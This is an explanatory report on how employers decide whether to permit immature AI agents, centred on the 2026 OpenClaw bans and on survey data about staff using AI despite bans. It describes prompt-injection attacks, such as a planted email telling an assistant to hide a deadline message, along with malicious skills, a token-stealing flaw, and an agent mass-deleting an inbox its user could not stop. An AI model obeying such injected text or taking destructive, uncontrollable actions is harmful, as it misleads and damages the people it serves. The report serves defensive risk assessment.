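# How organizations decide when immature AI agents are safe enough to permit

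## What organizations are deciding when they permit an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through other programs, without a person directing each step. Employees can now install agents that read their mail, run commands on their computers and move money, often before anyone at their employer has examined how those agents fail. The employer must then decide whether to permit the agent, for which jobs and with what access. It usually has little evidence to go on because many agents are immature, meaning that nobody yet knows their failures, security flaws or limits well enough to predict how they will behave in a given job.

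### From chatbot to agent

An employee using a chatbot to clear an inbox copies in a message, asks for a reply, reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent with access to the mailbox reads the new messages itself, decides which ones matter and what each needs, and then acts, for example by archiving a newsletter, accepting a meeting or replying to a customer. It checks the result and moves on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome as the defining feature of an agent. An employee who reads a chatbot's bad draft can rewrite it before sending, but an agent's bad reply has already reached the customer by the time anyone notices it.

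*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, makes much the same distinction. Generative AI makes text, images or other content for people to use, while an agent pursues a loosely specified goal by acting through connected software. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that adopt agents, classes a workflow as plain automation rather than an agent if someone has fixed every step in advance. A mail rule that files every newsletter in a folder is one example. An agent makes sense when the employer can state the goal and the constraints but cannot list the steps.

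### Autonomy and authority

An agent's autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without a person's direction. Its authority is its set of permissions to read, write, send, spend or delete. The World Economic Forum also includes in authority the power to represent the organization and, where explicitly granted, to make binding commitments. An inbox agent that answers a supplier's offer may therefore need authority beyond its technical permissions.

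The employer or the developer can set an agent's autonomy and access regardless of the underlying model's capability. For example, a company could require human approval for a very capable model's actions, yet give a mediocre model its bank credentials. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision and grade it by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the permitted level of autonomy to how much accountability the organization is willing to assume for the agent.

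Two examples show why the employer has to look at autonomy and authority together:

- A research agent roams freely through the company's contracts. It chooses what to open, in what order and when to stop, but it can only read. Its likely failures are a wrong answer or a disclosure, such as showing an employee a salary file. (If it can also open web pages, an attacker may get it to put confidential text into an address that it requests, so "read-only" needs checking.)
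- An invoice agent follows a tight script. It opens each invoice, judges whether the invoice matches a purchase order, and pays if it does. The match is the only thing it decides. One wrong match can send money to a thief, and the company may not get it back.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a formula that helps here:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

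A violation is a breach of a constraint fixed beforehand, and its severity runs from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high). Autonomy mostly affects the probability of a violation, since an agent that picks more of its own steps has more chances to pick a bad one. Authority mostly affects the severity. Suppose the research agent breaks a rule in 10% of its tasks, always with low severity, and the invoice agent does so in 1%, always with high severity. The research agent scores 0.975 (1 − 0.10 × 0.25) and the invoice agent 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1). The invoice agent scores higher even though its failures are the ones that could hurt the company. An employer therefore also needs a limit on how bad any single action can be, especially for consequential actions, which are those that have serious legal, financial, security or safety effects or are hard to undo. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of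 their overall reliability average because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

### Why an agent may be immature

Agents make errors that are hard to predict, even on tasks they have completed before. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 to operate a computer through its screen succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded every time on only about 36%. On roughly four tasks in ten, the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and a manager who saw one good demonstration could not tell those tasks from the dependable ones. Newer models can do much more than GPT-5, but capability is a poor guide to reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

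Agents are also open to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them. The attack can work because the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email reach the language model in one stream, and the model has no dependable way to tell which instructions it should follow. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email in the inbox tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a summary that looks complete and misses the deadline.

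In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. All the models were vulnerable, with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeding. The attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker usually cannot, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use. However, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users.

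Defences have improved a good deal since that competition. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers on one benchmark beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time when they had 15 tries. With 15 tries, they beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. Even a 0.2% rate is not negligible for a mailbox that anyone can write to, because a thousand hostile messages as good as the benchmark's would succeed about twice. The choice of model also matters more than an employee installing an agent is likely to realize. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 attacks found on the code-sharing site GitHub against five recent models. Four of the models followed none of the attacks, while the smallest and fastest followed eight.

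The problem is milder for chatbots than for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when attacks were delivered directly in chat, and more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. A chatbot's good safety record is therefore weak evidence that an agent running on the same model is safe.

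Excessive permissions turn these failures into damage. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an email assistant that can write to any inbox when it needs only one, and a procurement agent that a company has given broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the procurement agent gains all of that access and can approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

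Weak logs then make the damage hard to find. In the procurement case, the records look legitimate because a trusted agent took every recorded action. When several agents share a task, each may log only part of what happened, and long chains of reasoning fill the logs with repetitive material. Dziemian and colleagues point out that most agents show users a history of their actions, but these histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

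### Maturity belongs to a job

A product's maturity depends on the setting in which it is used. VentureBeat compared results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for one model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do better. *LivePI* (2026), a test of agents in realistic conditions, found that success also varied by channel. Injections by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases depending on the model, while injections through group chat worked against every model tested.

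An organization has to specify an agent's job before it can judge whether the agent is safe. One participant interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described an organization that lets agents analyse and modernize old software autonomously but leaves high-stakes architectural decisions to people. The World Economic Forum recommends authorizing an agent separately for each workflow, even when the same agent serves several.

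### The possible answers

The employer can give one of five answers for each job. In the table, a sandbox is an isolated environment where people can try an agent without touching real systems or data.

| Answer | What it means for an inbox agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Staff may not connect it to work mail | Some staff use it secretly; others lose a useful tool |
| Leave unaddressed | No rule exists, so each employee decides | Nobody has assessed the agent or knows who uses it |
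| Allow in a sandbox | It sorts invented mail in a test account | The trial misses problems that only real mail would bring out |
| Allow with limits | It reads and drafts, and a person approves each reply | It discloses what it reads; people approve without looking |
| Allow generally | Staff may use it on any mail, with all their own permissions | Any error or attack can reach everything the employee can reach |

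If an organization sets no policy on an agent, each employee can give it all the authority that employee has, so not deciding is less cautious than it may look. An organization that permits an agent with limits might let it only label messages, or might let it answer routine enquiries alone and require it to ask before doing anything else. Human approval is a weaker limit than it sounds, because people who approve hundreds of actions a day tend to stop reading them. A firm can also set different rules for different departments, such as banning the agent from the legal department's mail while the sales team tries it in a sandbox.

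### Who decides, and what a wrong answer costs

The decision usually involves several people. In the World Economic Forum's scheme, a business or deployment owner defines the agent's job and answers for its results. Risk, compliance and legal staff approve the delegation, security staff check the controls, and a named risk owner accepts the remaining risk. In smaller firms, one person may hold most of these roles. Everyone involved can lose something if the organization wrongly permits an agent or wrongly refuses one, though the losses differ.

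If the security team wrongly approves an agent, the access it approved can lead to a breach. If it wrongly refuses, employees may run the agent on personal accounts and laptops, where the team can't see it. Legal staff who wrongly agree may face a leak of personal data or an unintended commitment by the company, but if they wrongly refuse, employees may put the same data into a consumer service with which the company has no contract. The business owner answers for bad payments and angry customers after a wrong approval, and loses time savings after a wrong refusal. The risk owner signs approvals, so their name is on the decision if things go badly, but they don't sign refusals. If staff use a refused agent anyway, the company bears a risk that nobody has formally accepted.

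The harm from wrongly permitting an agent is easier to see than the harm from wrongly refusing one. An incident has a date and a person who approved the agent, but nobody may ever count the slower work and hidden use that result from a refusal. People who expect blame for incidents and no credit for saved hours have good reason to refuse, even when permitting the agent with tight limits would serve the organization better.

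### Shadow IT and unsanctioned use

Refusing to permit a technology can lead staff to use it secretly, a problem that predates AI. Shadow IT is the use of any technology at work without the IT department's approval, such as a personal cloud account for company files. *Shadow IT*, a 2023 guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes it mostly to people trying to get their work done despite inadequate tools or slow approval processes, and rarely to malice. The main problem, according to the guide, is that the risk may be nil or critical and the organization does not know which. Some shadow IT later becomes normal. The New Zealand Government's *Why people use shadow cloud* gives the example of personal mobile phones, which staff once used for work without approval and most organizations now accept.

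Unsanctioned use, or shadow AI, is the use of an AI tool for work without the employer's approval, whether the employer has forbidden the tool or never reviewed it. According to Thomson Reuters, it differs from older shadow IT in that AI tools generate content and shape decisions, often without any record of how. Agents can also take actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that an attacker who exploits an agent could gain its data, services and privileges. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the agency as expecting staff to keep adopting AI services before their employers can assess them wherever security policy does not meet business needs. This forecast covers AI tools in general and does not measure the effect of banning agents.

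The first AI tools that employers banned were chatbots. In 2023 JPMorgan Chase, Samsung, Apple and other large companies restricted or banned ChatGPT and similar services, mostly because they feared staff would paste in confidential material. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* mentions that Samsung engineers had done this with source code. Later that year OpenAI began selling a business version of ChatGPT with a promise not to train its models on customers' data, which addressed part of the concern. When companies blocked OpenClaw in 2026, an open-source agent that staff could install themselves, they had to consider both what employees might type into it and what it might do with those employees' access permissions.

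## Blocking an unvetted agent first: the OpenClaw bans of 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 and renamed it several times, so many early warnings call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. It sends the user's request to an outside AI model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and carries out the actions the model chooses, which can include reading mail, moving files and running commands.

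According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw needs access to root files, passwords and other credentials, browser history and cookies, and all files and folders on the computer to work as designed. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so an agent that has them can often act in a user's accounts without a password. Users can also install "skills", folders of instructions for particular tasks, which strangers publish on a public registry called ClawHub. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's "only rule is that it has no rules", and that this was part of its appeal.

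*Agents Unleashed* traces OpenClaw's rapid rise in popularity to a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January 2026. Within days the project had 2 million visitors and millions of installations, and Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. Bizhankook reports that the visitor figure came from Steinberger. It covers the general public, so it is weak evidence of how many people ran OpenClaw at work.

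### The first bans

Massive, a company that routes web traffic for its customers, warned its staff not to use OpenClaw on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. Its rule was to "mitigate first, investigate second". A Meta executive told staff to keep the agent off company devices or risk losing their jobs. The software company Valere also banned it, and later let its research team test it under controlled conditions. These accounts come from a Wired report, which Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears* summarizes. One executive's threat is weak evidence of a company-wide policy at Meta, although headlines described a ban by the whole company.

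The South Korean internet company Naver, messaging company Kakao and second-hand marketplace Danggeun followed. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported on 9 February that all three had recently told employees, including developers, that they could not use OpenClaw freely inside the company. Korean firms had not formally banned a specific AI tool since the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier. According to Bizhankook, the companies acted because they judged that existing security systems could not adequately control an agent with access to internal systems.

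### What came out afterwards

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, involved a control page that the user opens in a browser and a gateway that receives orders for the agent. The page identifies itself to the gateway with a secret token. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, the page in versions before 2026.1.29 accepted a gateway address from a web link and connected to it without asking the user.

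An attacker could therefore write a link that, with one click, made the page send the token to the attacker's own server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attacker could then use the token to enter the victim's gateway, change its safety settings and run commands on the victim's computer. Setting OpenClaw to accept connections only from the same computer did not help, because the victim's own browser made the connection.

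The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and dates the fix to 30 January, three days before the public report. A company that let staff install OpenClaw on the day of Massive's warning would have run the flawed version for four days before a fix existed. The fix had been out for ten days when Seo reported the Korean bans, so this flaw was no longer a good reason to block an updated copy.

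Malicious skills were a more lasting problem. The security company Koi (2026) at first found 341 among the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, or about 12%. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, less than 8% of the total. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reports that the security company Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks. Unit 42 also explains that malicious skills are so dangerous because OpenClaw does not separate a skill from the agent's own authority, so whoever writes the skill can use every account the agent is logged in to.

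Many users had also left their control pages open to the internet. HackerNoob Tips cites a SecurityScorecard scan that found 40,214 such installations and judged 63% of them vulnerable. A Bitdefender scan found more than 135,000, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Such scans detect machines at internet addresses and usually can't tell whether the owners use them for work, so the totals show widespread careless installation but don't measure companies' exposure.

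Massive could not have known all of this on 26 January, but it could see that OpenClaw was designed to access private data, read material from strangers and send information out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", because a prompt injection in the material can direct the agent to send the data to an attacker. The later findings support the decision to treat OpenClaw as dangerous, but they don't show that the bans prevented a breach, since nobody can observe what would have happened at the same companies without the bans.

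### Why block before investigating

The argument for blocking first is that wrongly blocking an agent is easier to undo than wrongly permitting one. A company that blocks a safe agent for a month loses a month of its benefits, while a company that permits an unsafe one may lose something it can't recover. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Meta's director of AI safety watched OpenClaw start mass-deleting her inbox, could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". A backup might restore deleted mail, but it can't undo the leak of a customer list.

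Suppose an agent would save 20 employees two hours a week each, and an hour is worth $60. Blocking the agent would then cost $2,400 a week. If a leak of customer credentials would cost $500,000, the block is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a leak each week by more than 0.48 percentage points (2,400 ÷ 500,000). When an agent is new, nobody at the company can say whether the risk is above or below that threshold, and a block gives the company time to find out.

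The same calculation can favor lifting the block. If an investigation finds a way to run the agent in isolation with a weekly risk of 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $500 a week, and the ban costs $1,900 a week more than it saves. The case for the block also depends on staff obeying it, and many don't when an employer bans an AI tool. If they move the agent to a personal laptop, the company pays for the block and keeps much of the risk.

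The research and advisory firm Gartner had recommended a block-first approach to AI browsers in December 2025. These browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, have a built-in agent that can visit sites, fill in forms and buy things for the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the firm's reasons, which include prompt injection, passwords lost to fake websites, confidential data sent to outside AI services and mistaken purchases. Gartner also worried that employees would use the browser to complete their security training.

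In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Gartner analyst Dennis Xu advises companies to block the browsers for now and run pilots once the products are more secure and reliable. He says the first users should understand AI well, stick to low-risk tasks without sensitive data, watch the browser as it works and stop it if it behaves oddly. Xu also recommends reviewing the security of the AI service behind each browser and blocking installation if the service fails, which implies that a browser whose service passes could stay in limited use even before the pilots.

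### How a temporary ban becomes permanent

Gartner's advice to block AI browsers "for now" gave no end date. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, a news article about the advice, the firm expected that understanding the risks would take "years, not months" and thought it unlikely that anyone could ever remove them all. A company that waits for the risks to disappear may therefore never lift its block. Gartner said that organizations with a low tolerance for risk might need a longer block. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 objected in Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last as a strategy, and wanted companies to assess the AI service behind each browser.

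A ban can also stay in force because nobody is responsible for reviewing it, and the fear of blame that leads people to refuse an agent also discourages them from lifting an old ban. A vague reason makes this worse. When a notice cites an unpatched flaw, staff can ask for a review once the patch arrives, but they have no such event to point to if it cites only the need to protect company information.

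OpenClaw's own developers describe a similar outcome. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) wrote in September that IT's default stance in most organizations was still to ban such agents altogether. Lin based this on feedback from organizations but gave no count, and the post announced a product meant to solve the problem. It is weak evidence of how common the bans are, and it doesn't show whether companies reviewed their bans and kept them or forgot about them.

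A ban on a named product also becomes less useful as other software gains the same abilities. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) argues that "You can ban Comet and Atlas, but you cannot ban Microsoft," and points to agents inside Slack, Zoom and Google Workspace. Thurrott notes that Edge, the browser that comes with Windows, already met Gartner's definition of an AI browser. This is a good reason to define a block by what the software can do, but not to give up on blocking. An employer usually has a contract with Microsoft and some central control over its settings, and has neither for an agent that an employee downloaded independently.

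### What a block covers and how to enforce it

A Kakao representative told Seo that the company's notice restricted OpenClaw "on our internal network and work devices" to protect the company's information assets. This wording covers an office laptop, but it does not clearly cover an employee who runs OpenClaw on a Mac Mini at home and connects it to a work calendar. Many enthusiasts had bought Mac Minis, so the gap mattered in practice.

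| Scope | How the employer enforces it | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Company devices | Security software stops the download or the program from running, and searches for existing copies | An agent on a home computer that logs in to work accounts |
| Company network | Filters block the agent's websites and traffic, including from personal phones on the office Wi-Fi | The same phone on a mobile connection |
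| Work accounts | Administrators limit which apps can connect, and cancel access already granted | An agent that uses the employee's own logged-in browser |
| Personal devices holding work data | The employer refuses logins from devices it does not manage, or relies on a written rule | Files already copied to the device; staff who ignore the rule |

Device blocks are the easiest to automate. Zscaler, which sells such tools, describes combining URL and file-type filters to stop employees from downloading OpenClaw. Limits on access to work accounts reduce the main danger more, since an agent on a home computer can do little to the company without access to its systems. These limits also affect legitimate apps, so the IT department has to decide which ones to keep. For personal devices, the employer depends heavily on employees' cooperation unless it is willing to stop them from reading work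 email on their own phones.

Before it enforces any of this, the employer needs to know who already has the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* says some firms may not know that developers have installed it. Assured (2026) recommends using the monitoring software on employees' computers to find copies, and only then deciding whether to approve, restrict or refuse the agent. If a malicious skill has already copied the user's passwords, they will still work after the program is removed, so the company has to replace them and cancel any access the agent held.

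### Governments and vendors after the first bans

In February, China's industry ministry warned about insecure OpenClaw installations and urged organizations to check their exposure and strengthen authentication, but did not ban the agent, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. In March, the authorities sent state-owned companies and government agencies, including the largest banks, notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to anonymous sources in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

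The notices varied in strictness. Some employees could not install OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source described a ban that extended to the families of military personnel. Others only required approval before use. Under several notices, staff who already had the software had to report it so that their superiors could check it and possibly remove it. Around the same time, cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw. The restrictions and subsidies are consistent if the aim was to keep the agent away from sensitive state systems while an industry developed around it.

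Other governments issued warnings or set conditions. The Dutch data protection authority warned against using tools like OpenClaw where they could reach credentials, financial information or employee data. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), issued on 28 May, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told organizations not to run the open-source version in critical systems or near sensitive data. For other uses, it listed safeguards such as giving the agent its own credentials, recording every action and having a person approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It wanted software to enforce the approvals because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

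Some of the companies and advisers that had been wary of OpenClaw were soon working with it:

- By mid-February Massive had a product called ClawPod, which gives OpenClaw agents access to the web through Massive's network.
- Kakao later let outside developers connect OpenClaw to its platform for AI tools, as Digital Today reported. A company can do this and still keep the agent off its own staff's computers.
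- Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February. By May the company was testing a desktop product based on it.
- Gartner called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default" early in the year, according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). In May it held a webinar, Gartner's *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), that covered how to use OpenClaw safely, and mentioned growing demand from employees.

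The software improved unevenly. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install, but a reviewer at The Register found that it still did not turn on its sandbox automatically or encrypt stored passwords. OpenClaw Enterprise, which Lin announced a month later, adds firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, detailed permissions and records for auditors. OpenAI started the project and then gave it to the foundation that now runs OpenClaw, and Red Hat and Nvidia helped to develop it. Lin offered the unfinished version for internal pilots, with a full release due by the end of the year. A company that banned OpenClaw in January therefore has a different product to assess now. But in November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described OpenClaw as very useful but a major security challenge.

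### What a temporary block should state

A notice of a temporary block should include the block's scope, the reason for it, who owns it, when the owner will review it, what conditions would lift it and where staff can experiment in the meantime. The table compares Kakao's public statement, which was one sentence to a reporter, with an invented notice that includes all six. Kakao's internal notice may have contained more.

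| Part | Kakao's public statement | An example of a fuller notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal network and work devices | OpenClaw and similar self-installed agents, on company devices and on any other device connected to a work account |
| Reason | To protect information assets | The agent reads messages from strangers and can run commands, and we have not tested whether we can contain it |
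| Owner | None given | The head of IT security, by name |
| Review date | None given | 30 days from today |
| Conditions for lifting | None given | It runs on an isolated machine with its own limited accounts, we can see what it did, and a person approves anything it sends outside |
| Where to experiment | None given | A disposable virtual machine with invented data, which the IT help desk sets up on request |

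Thirty days is short, but facts about a new agent go out of date quickly. Between late January and mid-February OpenClaw changed its name twice and fixed a serious flaw, and its skills registry nearly quadrupled in size. The owner should have the authority to lift the block. Otherwise, the review may end with a recommendation that nobody acts on.

A place to experiment gives curious employees a permitted way to try the agent and produces some of the evidence the review needs. Sophos, a security company, considers OpenClaw safe to run only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. Valere's controlled test followed the same principle. No work accounts should be connected to the sandbox, because an agent with access to a live company mailbox can do real damage from any machine.

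The notice also needs a rule for a missed review. A good rule is to keep the block in force and send the overdue decision to the owner's manager, who then has to renew the block with a current reason or lift it. This is better than letting the block lapse, which would permit an agent that nobody has tested, or continuing it without escalating the decision, which can make it permanent, as critics of bans expect.

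## How many employees keep using AI after a ban

Nobody has reliably measured how many employees obey a ban on an AI tool. Surveys of unapproved AI use give figures from 27% to 71%, but most of them don't specifically count people breaking a ban, and almost all the evidence concerns chatbots. Two surveys compare workers whose employers ban AI with workers whose employers don't. In both, fewer people used AI under a ban, but 43% of staff with a ban still used it in a survey covering the US, Canada and Britain, as did roughly 20% in Denmark.

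### The headline figures

PagerDuty's survey comes closest to measuring how many employees break AI rules. In April 2026 the company, which sells software for managing IT operations, had the polling firm Wakefield Research survey 1,250 office workers in Australia, Japan, Britain and the US. All worked outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 66% had used AI at work despite believing that company policy did not permit it.

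Janke gives this figure once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI. If a tenth of the sample had never used AI, the second version would equal 59% of the whole sample. Neither version measures how often bans fail, because someone can also break the policy at a company that allows AI, for example by putting a customer's data into the wrong chatbot. Of the people who used AI for their jobs, 40% said they started after their employer introduced or approved a tool.

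TrustedTech, which sells Microsoft cloud services, surveyed 2,001 employees in Britain and the US in March 2026. *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* reports that 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 31% of the employees below them. TrustedTech counted any tool that the employer had not approved, vetted or integrated into its systems, not only tools it had banned.

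TrustedTech also gives an overall figure of 48%, which is too high for an ordinary workforce. It is halfway between the 65% for decision-makers and the 31% for everyone else, so about half of the sample were probably decision-makers. In a company where one employee in ten is a decision-maker, the same rates would give 34% (0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 31). Entry-level staff, at 36%, were above the average for everyone below decision-maker level, which doesn't fit TrustedTech's claim that use rises "almost perfectly with seniority".

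The highest figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, which reports that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. According to Turner's *Seven In Ten UK Employees Using Unapproved AI Tools, Microsoft Finds*, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees in October 2025. The lowest figure comes from Thomson Reuters. Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) reports that 34% of professionals across industries, and about 27% of those in government, said they used AI tools their organization had not approved.

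Gartner (2025) questioned security leaders rather than ordinary staff. It found that 69% of organizations suspect or have evidence that employees use prohibited public AI tools, as quoted in Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control*.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janke, for PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at large companies | Had used AI at work while believing that policy did not permit it | 66% |
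| TrustedTech | 2,001 UK and US employees, about half of them decision-makers | Use AI tools that the employer has not approved | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of those below them |
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees | Have ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% (51% every week) |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders | Suspect or have evidence that staff use prohibited public AI tools | 69% of organizations |
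| Butler, for Thomson Reuters | Professionals across industries | Use AI tools that the organization has not sanctioned | 34% (27% in government) |

### Why the figures range so widely

Much of the confusion comes from treating unapproved AI use as forbidden. The Microsoft, TrustedTech and Thomson Reuters surveys count workers whose company has no AI policy as users of unapproved AI, along with workers who defy a written ban. Digital Watch's *Unapproved AI tools boom in UK workplaces* reports that 28% of the workers in Microsoft's survey lacked an approved alternative. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that about 14% of TrustedTech's respondents used AI tools without knowing whether their employer had approved them. AI use by these workers may put company data at risk, but it isn't evidence that bans fail.

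The result also depends on the period covered. Microsoft's figure falls from 71% for people who have ever used an unapproved tool to 51% for people who do so every week. The first figure includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never used it again. The weekly figure is more useful to an employer that wants to know how much data is leaving the company.

Gartner's 69% is a share of organizations, so it can't be compared with the other figures as a share of employees. A bank with 50,000 staff and one suspected user counts as much as a firm where everybody uses ChatGPT. The wording also varies between reports. Infosecurity Magazine described the 69% as the share of security leaders who had evidence or suspected that employees were using public generative AI at work, which many employers allow. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* reports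 that in a Gartner survey of employees, over 57% used personal AI accounts for work and 36% downloaded or used unapproved tools on work devices.

The results also depend on who is surveyed. Commercial polls usually draw on panels of online volunteers, who may be keener on new technology than their colleagues. PagerDuty left out smaller companies, and the share of its respondents who had broken the rules was higher, at 72%, in organizations with 1,500 or more employees. Censuswide ran the Microsoft and TrustedTech surveys less than six months apart, but used different questions and samples and got very different numbers.

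Nearly every sponsor also sells something it presents as a remedy. Microsoft sells the Copilot assistant, and TrustedTech sells help with setting it up. PagerDuty recommends moving staff to "proven platforms" with governance and automation. A company with a remedy to sell has an incentive to choose a broad question and lead with the largest answer, though this is no reason to think that anyone invented the numbers. Companies also use the same kind of finding to promote opposite products. Palo Alto Networks uses Gartner's 69% to promote stricter control of employees' computers, while the training company Section uses its own survey to argue that bans don't work and employers should train their staff.

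### What people say they would do

TrustedTech asked people whether they would keep using AI tools if their workplace banned the tools and they faced disciplinary action. 37% of decision-makers and 19% of the employees below them said yes. With one decision-maker for every nine other employees, this works out at about 21% of the workforce. TrustedTech concludes that a ban aimed at junior employees "would largely hold", contrary to the usual claim that bans are useless.

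The reason for a restriction may also matter. Of the decision-makers, 47% said they would probably use personal, unapproved tools if their employer restricted access to save money, ten points more than said they would defy a ban backed by discipline. The two questions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reason, but people may respect a rule about security more than one about software costs.

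Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what people would do. Some who say they would defy a ban would stop after the first warning, and some who promise to obey would use ChatGPT on their phones when a deadline was near. People who already work under a ban provide better evidence.

### The Section survey

Section's *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company* provides the most useful commercial comparison. It reports that 11% of companies explicitly banned AI and another 26% had no stated position. In companies with bans, 43% of knowledge workers used AI, compared with 64% in companies with no stated position. Section (2025) announced the 43% figure in January 2025, from a survey of 5,000 knowledge workers in the US, Canada and Britain, so it describes workplaces of about two years ago.

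Section calls the 43% "regular" users, but almost half of them used AI less than once a week. Nearly 6% of employees under a ban used it daily, and another 17% used it at least once a week. In its press release, Section wrote only that the 43% "still use it", so the comparable figure for the silent companies is the 64% it reports were "using it". Weekly use was about 23% under a ban and at least 33% at the silent companies. On both measures, use under a ban was about two-thirds of use at the silent companies.

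The 21-point gap is too big to be due to chance. If the 11% and 26% also describe the respondents, about 550 of them worked under a ban and 1,300 at silent companies. With random samples of those sizes, the gap would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

People who think that bans fail can point out that more than four in ten employees used AI anyway. People who think that bans work can point out that use was a third lower. Both are right about the figures. Section concludes that "Banning it doesn't work", but its own comparison gives as much support to the claim that banning works in part. Neither side can be sure that the bans caused the difference, for several reasons:

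- **Different jobs.** Section found hidden use most common in fields such as healthcare and finance, which handle sensitive data, and in retail and food, which have fewer desk workers. If bans are concentrated in the same fields, their staff might use AI less even without a ban.
- **Denial.** Staff under a ban have a reason to hide their use, even from a pollster. Suppose 64% of employees really used AI in both groups, but one user in three at the companies with bans denied it. The survey would then find 43% there, which is what Section found, even if the bans had changed nothing.
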